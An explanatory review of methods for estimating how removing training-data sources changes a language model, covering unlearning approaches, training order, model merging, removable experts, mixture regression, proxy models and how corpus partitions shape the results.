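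Even this is weak evidence, because a correlation across eight datasets must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant, and only the two WinoBias results for equal sizes do. Isonuma and Titov split each test set into 4 to 13 parts and averaged the correlations, which reduces noise from the choice of test examples but doesn't increase the number of removed datasets. UnTrac could also rank all eight datasets correctly and still exaggerate every effect tenfold, as gradient ascent does in the mean example if it runs for too long.

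A smaller fine-tuning experiment tested whether answer format distorts the estimates from unlearning. If a model unlearns a task with numerical answers, it might stop giving numbers for every task. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on two tasks, finding the next number and counting the letters in a word, each with answers written in digits or in words. They then tested it on the digit version of the next-number task. UnTrac correctly ranked both next-number datasets above both letter-counting ones. Answer format still had some effect, though, because UnTrac ranked letter counting in digits above letter counting in words, while retraining gave the opposite order.

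UnTrac took about four hours of computing per training dataset in the OPT test, and UnTrac-Inv took about half an hour per test set, not counting evaluation. UnTrac-Inv therefore needs much less computing time when there are many sources and few test sets.

### Forgetting parts of Llama 2's training data

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, applied unlearning to a much larger model, Llama-2-7B. They unlearned 48 datasets one at a time and measured the results on 31 benchmarks. Their method, GRACE, applies gradient ascent to the target dataset until perplexity on other text rises above its original level, then trains on other text until that perplexity recovers, and repeats the two steps.

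GRACE stops unlearning when the model's perplexity on the target text reaches the original model's perplexity on a shuffled copy of that text. Zhao and colleagues make the copy by cutting the text into short pieces and shuffling them. They reason that shuffling destroys the text's meaning but keeps its vocabulary, so a model that predicts the real text no better than the original model predicts the shuffled copy has completely forgotten it.

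This rule almost certainly removes too much. A model that had never trained on Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still have learned English, and would have learned mathematics from textbooks and research papers, so it would predict the articles far better than it would predict scrambled text. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned these articles, perplexity on them rose from 5.60 to 28.14, and perplexity on Wikipedia's physics articles nearly doubled, from 5.48 to 10.64. Leaving one subject of one encyclopaedia out of training seems very unlikely to make a model so much worse at predicting physics articles.

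Zhao and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of precision, because physics was damaged most and linguistics hardly changed. That ordering is sensible, but they also describe history, psychology and law as unaffected, when perplexity rose by 12, 15 and 8 per cent respectively. The figures suggest that GRACE damages related knowledge more than unrelated knowledge, but they don't show that the damage equals the effect of removal.

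Zhao and colleagues may also have unlearned text that Llama 2 never trained on. Llama 2's corpus isn't public, so they used RedPajama, an open replication of the original Llama's corpus, and a separate collection of programming solutions. If the model never trained on a text, the true effect of removing it is zero. Gradient ascent on that text would still change the model, and the experimenter would record the change as the text's contribution.

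The results are therefore better treated as hypotheses for removal experiments. Forgetting books caused a larger than average decline in 16 capabilities, and forgetting GitHub code did so in 14. Zhao and colleagues also compared the datasets' patterns of effects across capabilities, and found correlations above 0.95 among economics, quantitative finance and statistics papers. They infer that these sources can largely replace one another, but two sources can support the same abilities and still add to each other's effects. Testing for redundancy would require unlearning the sources together as well as separately, to measure their interaction. Zhao and colleagues consider retraining a model of this size impractical, but they plan to test their suggestions by training a model from scratch.

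### The order of training

Modern developers train a model in stages, such as general pretraining followed by instruction tuning and safety training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that this creates a problem for "local" methods, such as plain gradient ascent and UnTrac, which use only gradients computed on the data to forget. Training on the same datasets in a different order produces a model with different parameters. A local method that doesn't account for the order applies the same rule to each version, so it can't bring them all to the same retrained model.

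In linear regression with more parameters than data points, gradient ascent provably makes the predictions of two models trained on the same data in different orders diverge exponentially with the number of steps. The same happens in the mean example, where each step widens an initial gap between two models' predictions by 1 per cent, so after 200 steps the gap is 7.3 times as large.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, varying only the position of the safety dataset, from first to last. They unlearned the safety data and measured the fall in the average log-probability of refusals such as "Sorry, I can not assist you".

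| Position of the safety data | Fall for Llama 8B | Fall for Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | −0.9 |

These results are for plain gradient ascent. Deleting the safety stage leaves the same three stages in the same order wherever it came in training, so retraining without it would give the same model for all four versions. But the four versions differed widely after unlearning, and for Qwen 14B with the safety data last, unlearning made refusals more likely. The damage to other abilities also depended on the order, and changes in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points.

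This is good evidence that a local method can't be relied on to reproduce removal in a model trained in stages. But Yu and colleagues compared unlearned models only with one another, not with a retrained model, so their results don't show which history gives the best estimate. They also exclude methods that use the remaining data, such as GRACE. The OPT test avoided the problem of staged training because all eight datasets were in one mixture, but anyone who applies UnTrac to a current chat model will face it.

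### Averaging models trained on separate parts

If developers plan for removal before training, they can keep the effects of different sources separate. *Unlearning in LLMs* cites SISA training, which splits the data into shards so that a deletion requires retraining only part of the system. The survey notes that this doesn't help once a developer has trained a model in the usual way.

In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) train models on separate parts of a corpus to predict the results of training on many mixtures of those parts. They first train a seed model on books and Wikipedia, then train copies of it, each on a different part of the corpus. To predict how a model trained on parts A and B would perform, they average the parameters of the copy trained on A and the copy trained on B, and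 measure the merged model's perplexity. Each part needs only one training run, however many combinations they test.

For models with 130 million parameters, the merged models' perplexity on outside text correlated strongly with that of models trained on both parts. The correlation was 0.961 across 50 pairs of parts from a corpus of scientific papers and 0.993 across 20 pairs of Wikipedia topics. Merged models of this size also predicted results for models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.926. Covering all 231 pairs of 22 scientific fields using merged models would take 640 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 2,688 for training a model on each pair.

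When fields differed in size, the averaging method that gave the best predictions depended on the corpus. Na and colleagues split large fields into units and trained a copy of the model on each unit. For pairs of scientific fields, averaging within each field and then across the two gave a correlation of 0.984, while averaging all the units equally gave 0.848. For pairs of one scientific field and one Wikipedia topic, the first method gave 0.807 and the second gave 0.989.

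Removing a source from a mixture of n parts leaves n − 1, but Na and colleagues compared only mixtures with the same number of parts, so their results don't directly support using the method for plain removal. They better support using it for a named replacement, because comparing a merger of A and C with a merger of B and C estimates the effect of replacing A with B. All the copies also start from a seed model trained on 42 billion tokens, then train on at most 27 billion more. Like removal partway through a run, the method therefore covers only what a source adds late in training, and Na and colleagues tested it only for perplexity.

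### Models with removable experts

A mixture-of-experts model keeps its parts separate instead of averaging them. Each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. *DEMix Layers* (2021) introduced a language model with experts for different domains that developers could add or remove after training.

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to data owners who don't want to share their text. Each owner starts with a copy of a public model that has seven billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner uses it to set up a model with two experts, both initially identical to the public model's networks. One expert and the layers that relate tokens to one another stay frozen, while the other expert is trained on the owner's data. The owner also trains a router vector, which determines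 how strongly each token matches the new expert. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen public model, the experts can be used together without having been trained together.

The developer combines the experts by putting them side by side and stacking their router vectors. The full model has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The router activates four of the eight for each token. In a smaller test with four experts, the model averaged 46.7 across 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 for a version whose experts hadn't trained alongside the public model.

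Dropping a source means deleting its expert and router vector, with no further training. Shi and colleagues tried this with news, a domain they defined by using a classifier to pick out news articles from a web corpus. They had kept these articles out of the public model's training. Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for generating news but hardly changed its scores on unrelated tasks.

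News was an easy test, however, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news generation, compared with 77.7 for the news expert alone and 80.7 for the full model. Mathematics would have been a more informative test, since the public model scored 8.2 and the mathematics expert scored 53.1.

In one sense, dropping an expert gives an exact leave-group-out effect. Each owner trains independently, so deleting an expert leaves the same model that the developer would have built if its owner had never taken part. This holds for FlexOlmo's basic training procedure, but not if the developer uses an optional final stage that tunes all the router vectors together on public text, because the remaining vectors have then adapted to the deleted expert. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) argue in *MetaMoE* that isolated training makes FlexOlmo's experts harder to coordinate, and they fine-tune the merged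 experts jointly on public data. This may improve the combined model, but deleting an expert afterwards no longer gives the model that would have existed without it.

The exactness also applies only to models trained the way FlexOlmo is. In an ordinary model, every source shapes the same parameters. Training on news might help such a model follow arguments or keep track of people across a document, which might help with tasks unrelated to news. Retraining without news would remove that benefit, but the remaining text would also shape the parameters differently and partly make up for its loss. In FlexOlmo, the other experts never trained with the news expert, so they didn't learn from it and couldn't compensate for its removal. Removing it left performance on unrelated tasks largely unchanged partly because the design keeps sources apart.

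Dropping the expert also shrinks the model by about four billion parameters, whereas retraining an ordinary model without the data would leave its size unchanged. The router then sends the dropped expert's tokens to other experts. Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router tuning, while the joint model averaged 46.3 with equal compute and 51.5 with twice as much. They didn't retrain the joint model without news, which would show how closely dropping an expert matches retraining without its data.

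Removable experts also differ from a model that names its own sources. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tag its responses with the relevant dataset, and the tags were correct about 96 per cent of the time. A correct tag identifies the dataset that a response belongs to, but it doesn't show that the response would change if the dataset were removed. Developers can also tell the model to suppress a dataset. The model then refuses related questions but keeps everything it learned from that dataset.

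## Predicting removal from small models and trial mixtures

Removable experts only work if developers build the model around them. Another approach uses ordinary training. The experimenter trains hundreds of small proxy models, each on a different mixture of the same groups, and fits a function that predicts a model's loss or score from its mixture weights. To estimate the effect of removing a group, the experimenter sets its weight to zero in the function and compares the prediction with the one for the full mixture. Developers mostly use such functions to choose a mixture for a large model, so most of the evidence concerns that task rather than removal.

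### Setting a weight to zero

The simplest function is linear. Each group has a coefficient, and the predicted loss is the average of the coefficients, weighted by the mixture weights. When a model is trained on one group alone, that group's weight is one and the others are zero, so the predicted loss is that group's coefficient.

Take a group with weight w and coefficient b. Let L be the predicted loss of the full mixture, and r the predicted loss of a mixture of the other groups in their original proportions. Then

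L = w·b + (1 − w)·r.

Removing the group and scaling up the rest gives a predicted loss of r. Solving for r and subtracting L gives the removal effect:

r − L = w(L − b)/(1 − w).

With w = 0.2, L = 3.00 and b = 2.80, the loss rises by 0.2 × 0.20/0.8 = 0.05. If b is higher than L, removing the group lowers the loss. If another group with coefficient b′ takes over the removed group's whole budget instead, the loss changes by w(b′ − b).

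A function of the mixture weights alone can't predict the effect of training on fewer tokens. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) also uses the number of parameters and training tokens to predict the loss, so an experimenter could set a weight to zero and reduce the number of tokens at the same time.

### Straight lines and curves

A linear fit is least trustworthy at zero weight, because the first tokens of a domain often matter most. For example, a model learns much more from its first million tokens of code, when the layout and symbols are new to it, than from another million after it has already trained on a billion.

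Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed functions that allow for this. *Aioli* (2024), which compares several mixing methods, gives their main function as an exponential curve:

loss = c + a·exp(−Σ kᵢwᵢ).

Here c is a floor that the loss approaches, and kᵢ measures how much group i helps. The removal formula still works if we replace L, b and r with log(L − c), log(b − c) and log(r − c). With c = 2.00 and the same figures as before, the effect is 0.057, close to the linear estimate.

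The two functions differ much more for a distinctive group. Suppose training on the group alone would give a loss of 2.10, because the test text closely resembles the group's text. The table compares an exponential curve with a straight line that has the same values at weights of 20 and 100 per cent.

| Weight of the group | Loss on the curve | Loss on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.78 | 3.23 |
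| 20% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 2.32 | 2.55 |
| 100% | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Removing the group from the 20 per cent mixture raises the loss by 0.78 on the curve but by only 0.23 on the line. Extrapolating to zero from the curve's slope at 20 per cent, much as a first-order influence function does, gives a rise of 0.58. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* treats removing data, slightly reweighting it and replacing one mixture with another as separate counterfactuals, and warns that an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another. In this example, the slope is exactly right for a small change in weight but gives an estimate a quarter too low for removal.

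*Aioli* reports that the exponential function fits well, with an average R² of 0.991 across six data settings. This is good evidence that the function works for mixtures like the ones tested, but little evidence that it works when a group's weight is zero, unless several of those mixtures left a group out entirely.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *RegMix* that the shape also differs between domains. They plotted hundreds of proxy models' losses on each domain against that domain's weight. For DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics problems, the points lay close to a straight line on log-log axes. The loss would be infinite at zero weight if it followed such a line exactly, so the relationship must change before zero. For most other domains, including the web text of Pile-CC, a domain's own weight predicted its loss poorly, probably because other domains contain similar text.

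### Choosing the trial mixtures

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models, each with one million parameters, on a billion tokens apiece. The text came from 17 domains of the Pile, a public corpus. The researchers drew the mixtures at random, allowing each domain's weight to range from 0 to 100 per cent but usually giving more weight to larger domains. Together, the 512 runs took about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train one model with a billion parameters.

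They then predicted the loss on Pile-CC with a linear function and with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and can represent curves and interactions. On 256 new mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.90 for the linear function and 0.98 for the trees. The linear function therefore missed some curvature or interaction between domains, but this test doesn't show how much of each. The trees have a weakness when a domain's weight is zero, because they predict the same loss for all weights below the lowest one at which they split the data.

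A smaller experiment used 100 websites as the groups, including en.wikipedia.org and techcrunch.com, with 1,000 proxy models. The correlations were again 0.90 for the linear function and above 0.99 for the trees. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring what one publisher contributes. It is still much easier than measuring a removal, because random mixtures of 100 websites differ greatly from one another, while removing one website leaves the corpus almost the same.

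Individual coefficients can be unreliable even when the overall fit is good. In Liu and colleagues' linear fit, more text from PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, appeared to reduce the loss on every other domain. They present this as a surprising interaction, but the coefficients may be poor estimates, because PhilPapers is one of the Pile's smallest domains and usually had a tiny weight in the trial mixtures.

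In *LinMix*, Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) address this problem by changing the mixtures instead of the function. They describe mixture regression as a form of data attribution in which domains take the place of single documents. To build a mixture for a proxy model, they shuffle the domains and give each in turn its maximum weight until the mixture is full. The next proxy model uses the same order in reverse. Every domain except at most one is therefore either at its maximum or absent. In their main experiments, the maximum is about six times the domain's natural share, low enough that the large model never has to repeat text.

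Their formulas show why this design is efficient. Suppose a corpus has 24 equal domains, each capped at six times its natural share, and the experimenter trains 512 proxy models. If the loss is linear in the weights, the estimated effect of removing one domain has a standard error of about 0.02 times the noise of a single run. Matching that precision by removing the domain directly would take about 5,000 runs with the domain and 5,000 without it. Part of the gain comes from using every run to measure every domain. The rest comes from varying a domain's weight between 0 and 25 per cent, which has a large effect, and then scaling the result down to the domain's natural share of about 4 per cent. If the loss is not linear, scaling down in proportion gives the wrong answer.

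Baniecki and colleagues report that with their mixtures, a linear function predicts new proxy results about as well as more complex functions. This is weaker support for linearity than it seems, because a straight line can pass through any two points. When a domain is nearly always either absent or at its maximum weight, the results reveal little about the weights in between. In the table above, a line from 3.78 at zero to 2.32 at 60 per cent would put the loss at 3.29 for a weight of 20 per cent. The estimated removal effect would then be 0.49 instead of 0.78, even with a perfect measurement of the loss without the group.

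Their own results suggest that curvature can matter. When they used the linear function to choose a mixture that would improve a billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the whole budget went to four of 24 topics. The resulting model scored 54.3 per cent, the same as a model trained on the natural proportions. When they instead assumed diminishing returns from each topic, the budget was spread more widely and the score rose to 56.8 per cent. This isn't conclusive because each mixture had only one run, and the same change made no improvement when they divided the corpus into 288 smaller domains.

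Redundancy causes a different error. If each run includes about a sixth of the domains, a coefficient measures what a domain adds to a corpus that lacks most of the others. A domain can therefore get credit for material that other domains also contain, even if removing that domain from the full corpus would change nothing. Baniecki and colleagues note that these coefficients resemble the Banzhaf value. An experimenter who wants to predict the effect of removal could reduce both errors by adding some proxy runs on the full mixture with and without the group.

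The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes two methods, MixMin and Mixtures of Data Experts, that train a separate model on each domain instead of on mixtures and average the models' predictions. Removing a domain then means leaving its model out of the average. These methods take far fewer runs than training on trial mixtures, but no model ever trains on two domains together, so they would miss an ability that requires both, such as translation between Welsh and English.

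### From proxy models to large ones

All these estimates describe small models. Liu and colleagues assume that mixtures keep the same ranking as the model and the training run get larger. To test this, they used the functions fitted to million-parameter models to rank 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the trees and 0.88 for the linear function. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, the trees put about 93 per cent of pairs of mixtures in the right order, and the linear function about 85 per cent.

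Baniecki and colleagues found a similar result over a smaller range. A linear function fitted to 30-million-parameter models ranked 60- and 100-million-parameter models with correlations of at least 0.95. When they used random mixtures close to the natural proportions, the correlation was at most 0.42. The function fitted the 30-million-parameter models badly too, so the low correlation doesn't show that data affect the larger models differently.

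In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well the losses of small models predict those of large ones, without fitting a function to mixtures. They trained models with between 40 million and 760 million parameters on ten training distributions. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or arXiv papers, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. The table gives R² between the losses of models with 57 million parameters and those of the largest models, which took 175 times as much compute. The last column is an approximate conversion that again assumes normally distributed losses.

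| Test text | R² | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 97% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning) | 0.99 | 97% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 | 94% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | 94% |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 | 89% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 | 80% |

Ten training distributions make 45 pairs, so a proxy would reverse the order of about one or two pairs on C4 and nine on SQuAD. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, also did worse on TriviaQA. On HellaSwag and COPA, another reasoning test, some small models answered no better than chance but were still useful proxies, because their losses closely tracked the large model's. This supports using loss to compare proxies, since accuracy near chance can hide the differences between them.

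These distributions differ from one another far more than most corpora change after a removal. Experiments with small models can easily show that Wikipedia and arXiv papers produce different models, but that is weak evidence that they can detect the effect of deleting one forum. *DataDecide* offers a harder test because some of its corpora differ only by the removal of code or Reddit. But at the noise levels measured there, some rankings of the large models would themselves change with new seeds.

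The ranking of datasets from small runs can also depend on the training settings, not just the data. Baniecki and colleagues cite *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* for the finding that proxy models trained with lower learning rates give results closer to those of larger models on which datasets are best.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't give the size of a removal effect. If every large model's loss is 1.00 lower than the corresponding small model's, removal has the same effect at both sizes. If instead the gaps in loss between large models are half as wide as those between small models, the ranking is unchanged but every removal effect is halved. To find that factor, an experimenter needs at least two large runs on different mixtures. Another option is to use a function that includes model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026)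 observes that Ye and colleagues' function needs an additional variable to extrapolate to larger models, and proposes a function of both mixture weights and model size.

The usual final test is to train a large model on the mixture that a method recommends. Ye and colleagues report that a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of their mixture performed about as well as one trained for 48 per cent more steps on the default mixture. Baniecki and colleagues trained four-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens, using mixtures meant to improve school mathematics. The model scored 33.7 per cent with LinMix's mixture, 21.4 with the natural proportions and 13.5 with RegMix's mixture. They trained each model once, but the 20-point gap between LinMix and RegMix is much larger than the run-to-run differences reported earlier for other models.

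Such comparisons need some caution because each paper tends to find its own method best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also compared several methods, including RegMix and the exponential function, and found that its own mixtures gave the lowest perplexity in every setting. Choosing a good mixture is also easier than estimating removal effects. A function that identifies which groups to increase can recommend an excellent mixture and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing one of them. A direct test would be to predict the large model's loss without one group, then train it without that group and compare.

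### Predicting the effect of a set of documents

Mixture regression treats all the documents in a domain alike. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts the effects of sets of individual documents. Its method, Group-MATES, takes a partly trained model, trains it briefly on one document and then on another, and measures how much its loss falls on 128 reference examples. After repeating this for about 80,000 pairs, it trains a second, smaller model to predict the fall in loss from the two documents' text.

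The prediction for a pair is

score of the first + α(1 − similarity/β) × score of the second.

α and β start at 1 and change during training. At those starting values, the second document adds nothing if the smaller model represents the two documents identically, and it adds its full score if their representations are unrelated. If the similarity is negative, the second document adds more than its own score. In one of the paper's examples, a document that uses greatest common divisors to solve an equation becomes more useful alongside a document that defines them. To build a larger set, the method adds documents one at a time, using the predictions for each candidate paired with the documents already chosen.

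Yu, Peng and colleagues tested the method on DCLM, a benchmark for selecting training data from a carefully filtered web corpus. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, adjusted so that random guessing gets zero.

| Method of selecting documents | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| MATES (scores single documents) | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| Group-MATES | 23.5 | 30.7 |

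Ignoring the relationships between documents lowered the smaller model's score to 22.7, so relationships account for roughly a third of the 2.2-point gain over random selection. For the larger model, the advantage over scoring documents separately was only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise between runs.

Group-MATES estimated the measured effects well when one document reduced the value of another, but it often missed strong cases in which two documents helped each other. It would therefore be more likely to detect that two reports cover the same event than that two texts teach a skill only in combination. Like removal partway through a run, it also measures only what a pair adds from one point in training.

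Choosing documents this way took 12 per cent of the total compute for the smaller model and 7 per cent for the larger one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that comparisons between methods should include such compute. It proposes testing rules derived from attribution against mixture regression and simpler filters on new corpora, giving each method the same total compute, including any spent on finding the rules. It expects attribution to justify its compute mainly where documents in the same broad group have opposite effects. This position paper reports no new experiments, but figures reported elsewhere show how demanding its test would be. Training 512 of LinMix's smallest proxies takes about 100 GPU-hours, while Matlin and colleagues' project to map OLMo3-7B's training data took about 37,000, although the two projects had different aims and used different chips.

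## How the division of the corpus changes the answer

Someone has to divide the corpus before anyone can fit a function to its mixture weights or train an expert on one part of it. A partition puts every document in exactly one group, and there are 115,975 ways to partition just ten documents. Two analysts with the same corpus, model and test can therefore report different findings just because they drew the groups differently.

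### Six kinds of partition

The simplest partitions group documents by their recorded origin, either a source, such as a publisher or dataset, or a web address. Sorting by address is easy to automate, but one publisher may own several sites, and one site may host thousands of unrelated writers.

Other partitions group documents by topic or format. A topic is what a document is about, such as health or law, and a format is the kind of document, such as a tutorial or a forum thread. People usually write the list of topics or formats, and a classifier then labels each document.

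Analysts can also cluster documents without a list of categories. A text encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means method then starts with K centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats until the groups stop changing. *CLIMB*, a method for choosing data mixtures, clusters embeddings because Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no domain labels. K-means can also group documents by their gradients, putting together those that would move the model's parameters in similar directions, so the groups depend on the model as well as the text.

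| Partition | A decision it matches |
|---|---|
| Source | Whether to license or drop a publisher's archive |
| Web address | Whether to obey a site's request not to crawl it |
| Topic | Whether to filter out a subject or collect more of it |
| Format | Whether to keep forum threads or product listings |
| Embedding cluster | How to weight a corpus that has no labels |
| Gradient similarity | How to weight a corpus for one particular model |

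Developers license text by publisher rather than by topic. If removing all medical text makes the model much worse, a developer has a reason to talk to medical publishers, but the result doesn't show what any one publisher's archive is worth. A developer who wants to filter out dangerous chemistry needs to group the text by topic instead, because the material is spread over many publishers and removing one would leave most of it in place.

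### Two sources and two topics

Suppose sources A and B each hold equal amounts of medical and sports text, and f is accuracy on a medical test. The developer replaces any part they remove with the same amount of general text from outside the corpus. Removing either source's medical part lowers f by 4 points, and removing either source's sports part raises it by 4.

| Effect of removing | Medical part | Sports part | Both parts |
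|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Source B | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Both sources | −8 | +8 | 0 |

Dividing the corpus by source gives an effect of zero for each source, while dividing it by topic gives effects of −8 and +8. An analyst who used the first division would conclude that neither source matters, and one who used the second would conclude that the content matters a great deal. Both sets of measurements are correct. Dropping source A leaves the score on this test unchanged, and filtering out sports text raises it by 8 points.

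The figures for combined removals assume that the effects of removing each part add up. This holds if accuracy is linear in the mixture weights and the same outside text always fills the gap. If the developer scales up the remaining text instead, the effects no longer add up, even when accuracy is linear. Removing A's medical part then lowers the medical share of the corpus from 50 to 33 per cent, while removing all the medical text lowers it to zero, three times as far. The topic effects become −12 and +12, and the source effects stay at zero because half of B's text is also medical. Redundancy between the two medical parts would also make the effects non-additive.

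An experimenter can test whether a publisher's text matters beyond its subject by comparing its removal with the removal of the same amount of text, with the same topics and formats, from other sources. If each removal lowers the model's score by 3 points, that kind of text improved the score, but other sources could have supplied it.

### How much partitions agree

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three partitions of the same 115,839 documents from SlimPajama, a public corpus with seven sources: arXiv, books, C4 (a filtered web corpus), Common Crawl, GitHub, StackExchange and Wikipedia. The first partition grouped the documents by source. The second used k-means to group them into seven clusters based on embeddings, and the third did the same with the gradients of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

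They measured agreement between partitions with normalized mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI). NMI runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a document's group in one partition predicts its group in the other. ARI is based on how many pairs of documents are together in both partitions or apart in both. It is scaled to equal 1 for identical partitions and average 0 for random ones with the same group sizes. In the medical and sports example, both measures are about zero because a document's source doesn't help predict its topic.

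On both measures, the embedding clusters matched the source labels more closely than the gradient clusters did, and the two sets of clusters matched each other least. This ranking was the same with 25 and 100 clusters. Xu and colleagues conclude that a domain, by which they mean any group in a partition, is a "method-dependent modelling choice" and not a property of the corpus.

That is convincing for topics and clusters but less so for sources. Dividing by publisher is a choice, but who published a page is usually a documented fact. SlimPajama's labels don't record it, though. C4's text also comes from Common Crawl, so articles from one newspaper can appear under both the C4 and Common Crawl labels. The sample may also exaggerate how well embedding clusters match sources, because it had at most 20,000 documents per source. That limit gives distinctive sources such as GitHub and arXiv far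 more weight than they have in the full corpus, where most text comes from Common Crawl and C4.

Some of the disagreement between embeddings and gradients may come from the clustering, since changing only the encoder changes many of the groups. In *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026), clusters of the same scientific abstracts from two encoders had an NMI of 0.642 and an ARI of only 0.318. *ISBC* (2026), which groups documents by short binary codes computed from their embeddings, reports ARIs between 0.045 and 0.169 for different encoders. Xu and colleagues also didn't train models with any of their groups removed, so their comparison shows that the groups differ but not whether removing them has different effects.

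### Building 24 topics and 24 formats

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which divides web corpora into groups that people can understand. They rejected dividing by website as too fine, since in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, about 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million had fewer.

Wettig and colleagues drafted broad topics and formats from existing lists of categories, including a web directory and the Wikipedia ontology. They then had a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, sort sample pages into the draft categories, and they revised the definitions after reading the results. They merged rare categories into larger ones, so manufacturing, mining and agriculture became part of "Industrial", and recipes became part of "Tutorials". The model often had trouble telling comment sections from discussion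 forums, so they merged the two. The final lists have 24 topics and 24 formats.

Labelling the whole corpus with such a large model would have taken a great deal of compute, so Wettig and colleagues instead trained two classifiers with 140 million parameters, one for topics and one for formats. They trained the classifiers first on a million labels from an eight-billion-parameter model and then on 80,000 labels from the large one.

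Topics and formats were nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.10. When Wettig and colleagues divided the same corpus into 24 embedding clusters, the clusters had an NMI of 0.46 with the topics but only 0.13 with the formats. Using 576 clusters changed these figures by at most 0.03. An analyst who relies on embedding clusters could therefore miss the effect of a format, such as a benefit from tutorials on every subject.

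To test whether the groups were useful, Wettig and colleagues applied RegMix, the regression method from the previous section, to each partition. They trained 512 proxy models per partition and chose the mixtures they predicted would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag together. For each mixture, they then trained a billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens. They made a combined mixture by multiplying the topic weights by the format weights.

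| Training mixture | Average of nine tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 51.6 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| Weighted by embedding cluster | 53.2 | 59.4 | 66.1 |
| Weighted by topic | 53.7 | 56.2 | 70.3 |
| Weighted by format | 53.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Weighted by topic and format | 54.6 | 60.1 | 69.7 |

The averages for clusters, topics and formats are within half a point of one another, which could easily be chance. The differences on single tasks are larger. Weighting by topic lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.3 points, even though HellaSwag was one of the two tasks it targeted. Weighting by format raised that score by 3.4 points. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the gain from topics was more than twice the gain from formats. An analyst who had tried only topics might have concluded that reweighting this corpus doesn't help with HellaSwag.

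The same labels help explain what a quality filter does. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with high educational value, raised the average to 54.2, and combining it with the topic and format weights raised it to 56.2. When Wettig and colleagues trained on unfiltered text in the same topic and format proportions as the filtered text, they kept up to 84 per cent of the filter's gain. A removal study that divides pages into "high quality" and "low quality" may therefore mostly measure the effect of topics and formats. But for a second filter, DCLM-fasttext, matching the topic and format proportions did much worse than using the filter itself.

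### Topics against sources

*Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (2025, later retitled *Topic over Source*) compared SlimPajama's seven sources with 12 topics drawn from the same corpus. To make the topics, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues grouped the corpus into 10,000 embedding clusters, and GPT-4o summarized each in one sentence. They then combined the clusters into 300 larger ones, which GPT-4o named and merged into topics such as science, law and relationships.

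They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. They chose the weights with either RegMix or temperature sampling, a formula that gives small groups more weight than their natural share. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks. Sampling in natural proportions scored 43.49.

| Method | Weighted by source | Weighted by topic |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 43.89 | 44.39 |
| Temperature sampling | 43.81 | 44.67 |

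Topics did better than sources with both methods, by 0.50 and 0.86 points. Peng and colleagues credit the topics' finer detail, since a source such as C4 mixes useful science pages with less useful entertainment pages. The explanation is plausible, but differences this small need repeated runs to confirm them. The 12 topics also had more weights to adjust than the seven sources. All documents in a group share one weight, and as Xu and colleagues point out, no method of choosing weights can recover distinctions lost in the partition. A useful control would be to split each source at random into smaller groups, which would match the number of weights without adding topic information.

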